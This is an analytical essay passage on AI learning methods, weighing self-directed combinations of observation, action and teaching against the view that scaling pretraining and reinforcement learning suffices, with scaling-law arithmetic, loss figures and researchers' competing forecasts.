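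Small versions of System M existed before it was proposed. *Active Choice of Teachers, Learning Strategies and Goals* (Nguyen and Oudeyer, 2018) describes a robot that learned when to explore by itself, when to imitate, and which of several teachers to imitate. A related system decided when and whom to ask for help in a game of air hockey, and Nguyen and Oudeyer found that it chose the best strategy efficiently. These robots learned a few motor skills, so they show that a machine can switch between ways of learning, but not that this leads to general intelligence.

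AI laboratories already combine several ways of learning, which is the main objection to the premise that current systems don't. Dreamer 4 first learns to predict video, then learns to copy players' actions, and finally practises for reward inside its own predictions. But engineers fixed that order, and most of the network stays frozen during the practice. Learning from observation (System A) therefore helps learning from action (System B), but System B doesn't improve System A. Frontier language models go through a similar sequence. The premise is true only in a narrower form, that current systems don't switch between ways of learning on their own while their weights change.

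Agents are starting to do some of the switching too. *EmbodiedRSI* (2026) describes a robot agent that chooses its next experiment by how much information it is likely to yield, and learns from reward which memories to use. The weights of the model that moves the robot stay fixed. On a measure of how quickly it learned, the full system scored 0.635, compared with 0.556 when it picked memories by simple retrieval. A language model that decides whether to search, run a test or write a note also does part of System M's job. But it stores what it learns in files instead of its weights, and how much this matters depends on how much a model can learn from notes.

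Another criticism is that the design isn't autonomous enough. Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, points out that System M's rules are fixed, so the learner can switch between modes but can never change how it decides to switch. Dupoux and colleagues anticipated this objection, since people do pick up new learning strategies, for instance at school. They argue, but haven't demonstrated, that a fixed System M could still produce such strategies by directing attention to teachers and letting the other two systems learn from them. This seems plausible, because a child who learns to use a dictionary has gained a new skill and may not need a new rule for when to seek help.

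Kalaitzidis also objects that System B reduces action to earning reward, while the psychologists Dupoux and colleagues cite, such as Vygotsky, saw action as part of a shared culture of tools and language. But as Kalaitzidis presents them, some of these psychologists deny that a learner can carry competence from one setting to another. Taken that far, the objection rules out every general learner.

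### Testing the sources together and apart

Dupoux and colleagues suggest judging the complete system by how many tries it needs to learn a new video game, compared with people, or by how many hours of speech it needs to learn a language as well as a child does. Kalaitzidis argues that such tests can't distinguish a self-directed learner from one that reaches the same score another way. GPT-6 Astra's success at ARC-AGI-3 suggests that Kalaitzidis is right about video games, since engineers had trained the model in stages and its weights didn't change while it played. Either the test can't detect whether a system combines the ways of learning, or learning a new game doesn't require combining them. The language test is still good, since no model has learned a language as well as a child does from the amount of speech a child hears.

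A better test of the argument would train the same system on the same sources, once together and once separately. Few researchers have done this. *Properties for Efficient Demonstrations to a Socially Guided Intrinsically Motivated Learner* (Nguyen and Oudeyer, 2012) reports that combining curiosity with imitation made a robot learner more precise over a wider range of movements, though the benefit could depend on what the teacher demonstrated.

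*Orca* (2026) describes a model trained in three ways: predicting how ordinary video continues, predicting how a scene changes after a given event, and answering questions about images. With question answering alone, it scored 10.2 at producing robot actions. Adding video prediction raised this to 32.6. With both kinds of prediction and no question answering, it scored 30.9 but couldn't produce text. The researchers found that using all three gave the most balanced results, though not necessarily the best on every measure.

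The most direct comparison comes from Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*. They used 50,000 recordings of an AI agent typing commands into a computer, in which each command is followed by whatever the computer printed. Developers normally train a model to predict only the commands. Zhang and colleagues also trained it to predict the computer's responses, with this loss:

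$$\mathcal{L}_\lambda = -\frac{\sum_{i \in \text{commands}} \log p_i + \lambda \sum_{i \in \text{responses}} \log p_i}{N_{\text{commands}} + \lambda N_{\text{responses}}}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the correct token and $N$ counts the tokens of each kind. If $\lambda$ is 0, the model learns only to copy the agent. If $\lambda$ is 1, it learns equally from what the agent did and what happened next. A third version learned from the responses first and the commands afterwards. All the versions then had the same reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of tasks they solved, for models with 4 billion and 8 billion weights:

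| Training before reinforcement learning | Command-line tasks, 4B, one try | Command-line tasks, 8B, one try | Command-line tasks, 8B, 16 tries | Code editing, 4B, one try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands only | 5.6 | 12.3 | 23.6 | 9.7 |
| Commands and responses together | 7.2 | 11.0 | 27.0 | 13.9 |
| Responses first, then commands | 5.3 | 11.9 | 23.6 | 10.0 |

Learning from both together usually helped, but learning from them one after the other brought almost no benefit, even though the two versions had the same amount of training on responses. All three versions scored about the same on the command-line tasks before reinforcement learning, so the difference appeared only once it began.

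Zhang and colleagues can partly explain this. At the start of training, the weight changes that improved the prediction of commands also improved the prediction of responses. Within 10 to 20 steps, the two sets of changes were almost unrelated, so training on commands no longer taught the model anything about their effects. The model trained only on commands ended up worse at predicting the computer's responses than it was before training. This is good evidence that copying actions and predicting their results teach a network different things.

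The gains are small, though, and at 8 billion weights the joint version did slightly worse with a single try. The error margins cover only repeated attempts at the same tasks, and repeating the training could change the results somewhat. The engineers still decided what the model learned from and when. *EmbodiedRSI* found that a robot agent learned faster when it chose its own experiments than when it explored at random. Neither study compared a system that chose its own mixture of watching and acting with one given the same mixture in an order set by engineers. Kalaitzidis recommends a similar comparison.

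## Whether scale alone would close the gap

Some leaders of the largest AI companies doubt that AI needs to choose its own mixture of watching, acting and being taught. They expect more compute and data to take today's methods, or something close to them, most of the way to general intelligence. Their evidence starts with scaling laws.

### What a scaling law predicts

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University trained language models of many sizes and found that the loss fell smoothly as compute grew. Researchers usually write such a law like this:

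$$L(C) = L_\infty + a\,C^{-b}$$

Here $C$ is the compute used in training, and $L_\infty$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know whether a writer will choose "big" or "large". The remaining term, $a\,C^{-b}$, is the reducible loss, and the exponent $b$ sets how fast it shrinks as $C$ grows.

If $b$ is 0.05, roughly the value Kaplan's team found, halving the reducible loss takes about a million times as much compute:

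$$\frac{C_2}{C_1} = 2^{1/0.05} = 2^{20} \approx 1{,}050{,}000$$

Ten times as much compute lowers it by only 11%.

These figures depend heavily on the exponent. Kaplan's team assumed that $L_\infty$ was zero. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated it instead, and increased the training data in step with the number of weights. Their results imply a $b$ of about 0.15, at which halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times as much compute. That is a large but plausible increase, a little more than the estimated increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

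Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, still considers the loss an excellent research tool. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it doesn't account for reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later.

### Why abilities can rise sharply while the loss falls slowly

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures in November 2026. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) argues that most techniques in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a huge amount of data. The losses below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each loss into the probability the model typically gave the right token, assuming natural logarithms.

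| Model | Loss | Probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

Only seven percentage points separate GPT-4 from a model that produced new mathematics. Such a small difference can matter partly because gains multiply over a long answer. A drop in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 per token adds up to 150 over 1,000 tokens, which makes a typical passage of that length $e^{150}$, or about $10^{65}$, times more probable. This overstates the gain in ability, because a model can write a working program without matching anyone else's word for word. But gains also multiply in any long task where every step has to be right, such as a robot folding clothes.

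The training loss is an average over all tokens, most of which are either easy or unpredictable. Suppose one token in a thousand decides whether a proof works, and a model raises its probability for that token from 1% to 90%. The loss on that token falls from 4.6 to 0.1, but the average falls by only 0.0045.

How much progress a fall in loss represents also depends on the lowest loss possible. *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026) reports Pachocki's point that nobody knows how low the loss could go, and that a small fall near the limit may bring a large gain in intelligence. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed about half of the reducible loss if the limit were 0.6, but only 16% if it were zero.

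A smooth law can sometimes predict the jump. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* that the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks followed a power law in compute. Suppose a model starts at 1% accuracy and the exponent is 0.2. Successive tenfold increases in compute would raise its accuracy to 5%, 16%, 31% and 48%. Someone who tested only the smallest model might conclude that it had no ability.

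This works for benchmarks that already exist. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The curves give good reason to expect that a larger model will be better, but they are much less useful for predicting what it will be able to do.

### The newest evidence on pretraining and RL

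Pretraining is improving faster than it has for years, at least at OpenAI. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 through 2025. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the figures as proof that pretraining has not plateaued. Mowshowitz points out that the same curve was nearly flat for almost three years, between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from the later stages of training and the shift to models that reason at length. So people were about right to say in 2024 that OpenAI's pretraining had stalled, but wrong to say that pretraining was finished.

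The curve covers only 13 models, and OpenAI measured them on a small sample of its own code. It also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, and an error would have to be large to hide a sevenfold change.

Some of the best evidence on RL comes from comparing models with similar losses. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. Their losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capabilities and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from RL. Epoch AI found that the best score on its own capabilities index began rising almost twice as fast around April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models and RL.

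In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov looked for the same effect in models whose weights anyone can download. Among reasoning models with equal losses, newer models were still better than older ones, and the rate of improvement was about half that of the best open models overall (plausible range 35% to 75%). Better text prediction therefore leaves about half of the recent progress in open models unexplained. Ivanov isn't sure the estimate applies to the leading companies' models.

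Anthropic's Dario Amodei told Patel that scores on a wide variety of tasks rise in proportion to the logarithm of RL training time, so each tenfold increase in RL adds about the same gain. The first increases took little compute because RL started small. DeepSeek used 3.75% as much compute on the RL for R1-Zero as on pretraining, so ten times as much RL would have taken a little over a third as much compute as pretraining. The next tenfold increase would have taken almost four times as much as pretraining. Some of the rapid progress since 2024 came from these early increases, which developers can't repeat.

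### Telling scale from new methods

Companies usually change the amount of compute and the training methods together. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to years of research and "big bets" across pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (making the model behave as intended). Nobody outside the company can say how much each contributed.

The scaling law shows why the loss doesn't settle the question. If a better method uses compute $e$ times as efficiently, the law becomes:

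$$L = L_\infty + a\,(eC)^{-b}$$

Multiplying $e$ by 50 lowers the loss exactly as much as buying 50 times as many chips. The AI company Magic reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched the pretrained version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro with about 1/50 of the compute.

Researchers can separate the effect of scale from that of better recipes by training old and new recipes with the same amount of compute. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained combinations of public model designs and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. At their largest budget, the newer text improved results as much as using 12 times the compute would have, and the newer designs as much as 3.7 times. These gains were mostly independent, so together they matched the effect of about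 44 times the compute.

Patel and Han's models were tiny compared with frontier models, and they suspect that careful selection of text matters less for large models, which have spare capacity for some low-quality text. They also think their test understates the value of model design. Much design research has gone into stopping large training runs from failing, and without it developers couldn't have used the extra compute. In that case, progress can't be neatly divided between scale and design, because the gains from each depended on the other.

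Epoch AI tries to separate the effects of scale and better methods in frontier models by comparing the growth in capabilities with estimates of the compute that developers used. This can give a reasonable average, but it is less reliable for any particular model because companies that buy more chips tend to improve their methods too.

A fairer test of "scale alone" would fix the recipe in advance and increase only its size. The K2 Team did this for pretraining by training four models of different sizes in the same way. No company has published such a test of a whole frontier recipe, including RL, tools and harness. Without one, when a new method succeeds, people who favour scale can say that compute made it work, and sceptics can say that the method was the missing idea.

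### The main positions

Rich Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* is the best-known argument for scale. Sutton reviewed seventy years of AI research in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. Researchers in each field built their own understanding into their programs, which helped at first but later limited further progress. General methods of search and learning overtook these programs as computers became cheaper.

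People often cite the essay in support of language models, but Sutton doubts them. He sees them as another way of putting human knowledge into a machine, because they learn from what people have written. A model trained to predict text learns what a person would say next, not what will happen next, and it has no goal that would make one result better than another. He told Sequoia Capital that training on synthetic (model-generated) data is "a big mistake". He expects agents that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, as learning programs overtook hand-written ones, and he is pursuing this approach at Oak Lab.

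Sutton's objection applies best to a purely pretrained model. A model trained with a proof checker has a goal and gets feedback on whether its proofs are correct, though engineers set the goal and the learning stops at release.

Amodei wrote down his own version, the "Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", in 2017. He argued that clever techniques matter little and that seven things matter a lot. Four are the amount of compute, the amount of data, the quality and breadth of the data, and the length of training. The fifth is an objective that can keep making use of more compute, such as predicting text or earning reward. The last two keep the calculations numerically stable.

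Amodei's main evidence is the step from GPT-1, which trained mostly on fiction, to GPT-2, which trained on a broad sample of the web and began to do things nobody had taught it. Given a list of house sizes and prices, it could roughly continue the pattern. Amodei thinks RL is following the same course as training broadens from mathematics contests to code and many other tasks. In February 2026 he gave a 90% chance of what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and about even odds of it within one to three.

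Amodei's hypothesis is hard to test because its list is broad enough to include many new methods. RL on language models counts as another objective that can use more compute, and a new way of learning from video could count too. But the hypothesis does imply that no fundamentally new kind of learning is necessary. It would be wrong if learning a job over several months required a new algorithm and turned out to be essential to general intelligence.

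Yann LeCun, who launched AMI Labs to build an alternative to language models, thinks their design is at fault as well as their training data. He has argued that a model that writes one token at a time must eventually go wrong. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being a fatal mistake, the chance of writing 10,000 tokens without one is $0.999^{10{,}000}$, or about 1 in 22,000. But many mistakes aren't fatal, because current models often notice them and go back to fix them. The agents that worked on Navier–Stokes wrote about 130 billion tokens.

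Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, helped start the era of scaling but thinks it has ended. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said that "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers", as Transformer reports. His main reason is that models generalise much worse than people. He compares a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins everything, but who will probably have a worse career than a friend who practised for 100 hours and did nearly as well. More practice makes the first student better at contests but doesn't give them the ability that the second has. Sutskever still thinks compute is useful, but that more of it won't be enough without new ideas.

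Demis Hassabis has named continual learning, long-term planning and consistency as weaknesses of current systems. He gives roughly even odds that one or two big ideas are still missing, and his forecast allows for some innovation even if none are. His view is closer to Amodei's than it first appears, because Amodei's company is also working on new methods, including continual learning. OpenAI is also looking for alternatives, and recently hired Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, to study new designs.

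In early 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 researchers, mostly academics, and 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. The survey predates models proving famous theorems, so it isn't a good guide to what researchers believe now. The question also didn't distinguish larger pretraining from scaling the whole training process, so respondents could have given the same answer for different reasons.

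### Does the need for data prove that something is missing?

One of the main objections, which Patel put to Amodei as a paraphrase of Sutton's view, is that a system with the core of human learning wouldn't need billions of dollars' worth of data, compute and specially built practice environments to learn to use Excel. Amodei agreed that this was "a genuine puzzle", compared pretraining with evolution, and said the puzzle probably doesn't matter.

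Models learn less efficiently than people, as the objection holds, but with enough data they can still become as capable. Models can also share what they learn. Suppose a model needs 100,000 times as much experience as a human trainee to learn a job. If a million copies then do that job, the training works out to a tenth of a traineeship per copy. This makes inefficient learning practical for skills that many employers want, such as using Excel. It doesn't help a model learn one podcaster's taste or one hospital ward's layout, because only one trainee's worth of experience is available.

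The objection is strong against larger pretraining, which adds more text but no new experience. It applies to the whole current training recipe mainly where practice is slow or private. It does not apply to scale in the broadest sense, because a more efficient learning algorithm would also be a general method that developers could run with more compute.

### Running out of recorded data

Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimate that there are about 300 trillion tokens of good public text. In 2024 they expected developers to use it all sometime between 2026 and 2032 if the trend continued. Sutskever made the same point that year when he called data the fossil fuel of AI and said there is only one internet.

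The scaling laws can be used to estimate how soon this could matter. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens, so if both grow equally, 90 times as much compute means about nine or ten times as much text. Halving the reducible loss of DeepSeek's 33-trillion-token run would therefore take about all the good text that exists if Hoffmann's exponent holds, and a hundred times more if Kaplan's does. Training repeatedly on the same text is a poor substitute for new text. Patel and Han cite evidence that dozens of passes over a small, carefully filtered collection work worse than training on a larger collection of lower quality.

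The limited supply of text is the best argument against relying on ever larger versions of the same pretraining, but it hasn't stopped progress yet. OpenAI's loss fell fastest in 2026, the first year in which Villalobos's team thought the text might run out. Patel and Han say that developers widely use synthetic data, but they haven't tested how much it can add to a limited collection of text. They warn that pretraining could stall if it doesn't add much, though they have no particular reason to expect this.

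A shortage of recorded data limits RL less, because a model that practises produces its own data, as AlphaProof did with its practice proofs. RL instead runs short of good problems and reliable ways to check the answers. Recorded data doesn't limit scale in the broadest sense, as AlphaZero showed in games and as Ineffable Intelligence hopes to show elsewhere.

### The record of sceptical predictions

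In January 2022 LeCun said on a podcast that no model trained only on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would ever learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, ChatGPT could answer such questions. Others predicted that language models would never have a new idea, but the proofs of 2026 have made that position very hard to defend. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist, still told the publication Transformer that even the most advanced language models will never invent truly new things, because a denser net still has holes. His company, Unreasonable Labs, combines language models with explicit logical rules and has showcased a strong, light, flexible sheet modelled on a butterfly's wing. When Transformer's writer and her editor gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model, it came up with something similar.

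This record is a good reason to doubt claims that language models will never do some specific task. It is weaker evidence that scale alone is enough, because many of the successes needed more than scale in the narrow sense. ChatGPT's answer about the table does count in favor of pretraining on text, but the rise from 0.5% to 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 came with new models, more RL and a harness that kept the model's reasoning.

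Optimists have a poor record too, especially about the physical world. In 2019 Elon Musk expected a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year. Driving is a skill where experience is slow to collect and rare cases matter most.

Sutskever declared the age of scaling over in November 2025, and within a few months OpenAI's loss began to fall seven times faster. His forecast may still have been right, although it looks like another failed prediction. According to the pseudonymous LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model behind the change as two years of research bearing fruit at once. If so, the change came from research with big computers, which is what Sutskever said would come next.

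### Cases that nobody trained for

Sutton's big world hypothesis implies that a model's users will eventually bring it something new, however much training it has had. Scaling can't remove this problem, because even a larger dataset is collected before the world changes again.

Scaling can make the problem smaller, though. Fewer things are unfamiliar to a model trained on more varied examples, as Ma and colleagues found when they changed the tablecloth and lighting around their robots. A model can also learn to handle unfamiliar things in general, and GPT-6 Astra's success at ARC-AGI-3's new games is evidence of this. Longer-term learning is much less impressive, as the small gains on Epoch AI's board game showed.

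Kriuk (2026) makes a more radical argument in the self-published monograph *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, that scale gives models enormous coverage but does nothing to let them change their own structure. A transformer with 70 billion weights remains a transformer even when a problem is better suited to a decision tree, a simple program that sorts cases by a series of questions. That is true of the network itself, but an agent with tools can write a program that builds the decision tree, run it and use the answer. The argument makes sense for something like the feel of a worn gripper, which an agent can't easily turn into a program.

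Of the four arguments, this is the strongest objection to the current recipe, because it would apply even if data never ran out. How much it matters depends on whether notes and long inputs are a good enough substitute for changing the weights. The argument is compatible with scale in Sutton's sense, since he wants to build a learner that never stops updating and has a great deal of compute behind it.

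### Letting scaled systems find the missing ideas

Even if LeCun and Sutskever are right that new ideas are necessary, AI systems might find them instead of people. Current methods could produce systems that are good at AI research without being generally intelligent, and those systems could discover a better learning algorithm. Scale would then close the gap indirectly. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes it as plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for this. The paper suggests that further RL and similar training might be enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems.

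In February 2026 Amodei estimated that coding models were speeding up progress at Anthropic by 15% to 20%, compared with about 5% six months earlier. Patel was sceptical and cited a study in which experienced programmers felt faster with AI tools but were about 20% slower. Amodei answered that commercial pressure leaves Anthropic no time for tools that don't work. The study tested older tools, but it is still a good reason to be wary of estimates based on impressions.

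The estimates are small because of Amdahl's law, which Amodei also mentioned. If AI makes a share $s$ of the work $k$ times faster, the whole job speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}$$

Suppose writing code takes up a fifth of a research project and AI does it ten times faster. The whole project then goes only 22% faster. Even if the coding took no time, the project would go only 25% faster. To double the pace, AI has to take over at least half of the process, including choosing experiments and interpreting results.

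杨 reports that, according to Pachocki, AI has begun to contribute ideas for pretraining algorithms at OpenAI. Pachocki thinks a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as early as 2027.

Each of the recent speed-ups has a more ordinary explanation than automated research taking off. gw suggests that OpenAI's falling loss came from two years of delayed human research combined with compute that the company hadn't yet used for pretraining. Anthropic's models also began improving about twice as fast in late 2025, which many people attribute to its coding agents. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI's models had a similar speed-up in 2024, when agents were too weak to have caused it. Anthropic may have begun large-scale RL a year after OpenAI did. If AI research assistants were already driving progress, OpenAI's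 models should have sped up a second time on the same index, but nostalgebraist finds that each company sped up only once. This is a good argument about the period up to late 2025, but it doesn't rule out a growing contribution from AI research assistants since then.

Some kinds of research suit AI better than others. Patel and Han pass on a suggestion from Ryan Greenblatt that automated researchers could improve training data by training small models on different selections of text, keeping the best selection and repeating. This could speed up pretraining considerably, since better text helped more than better designs in Patel and Han's experiments. But some results might not carry over to large models, and every test takes up chips that the company could use for something else.

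Researchers can test a new way of selecting training text within hours or days by checking whether it raises a model's score. Some abilities that models lack take much longer to measure. To find out whether a model can learn a job over six months, researchers have to watch it for six months or trust a simulation of the job. Automated research will therefore probably improve pretraining and RL sooner than it finds a way for a machine to learn like an apprentice.
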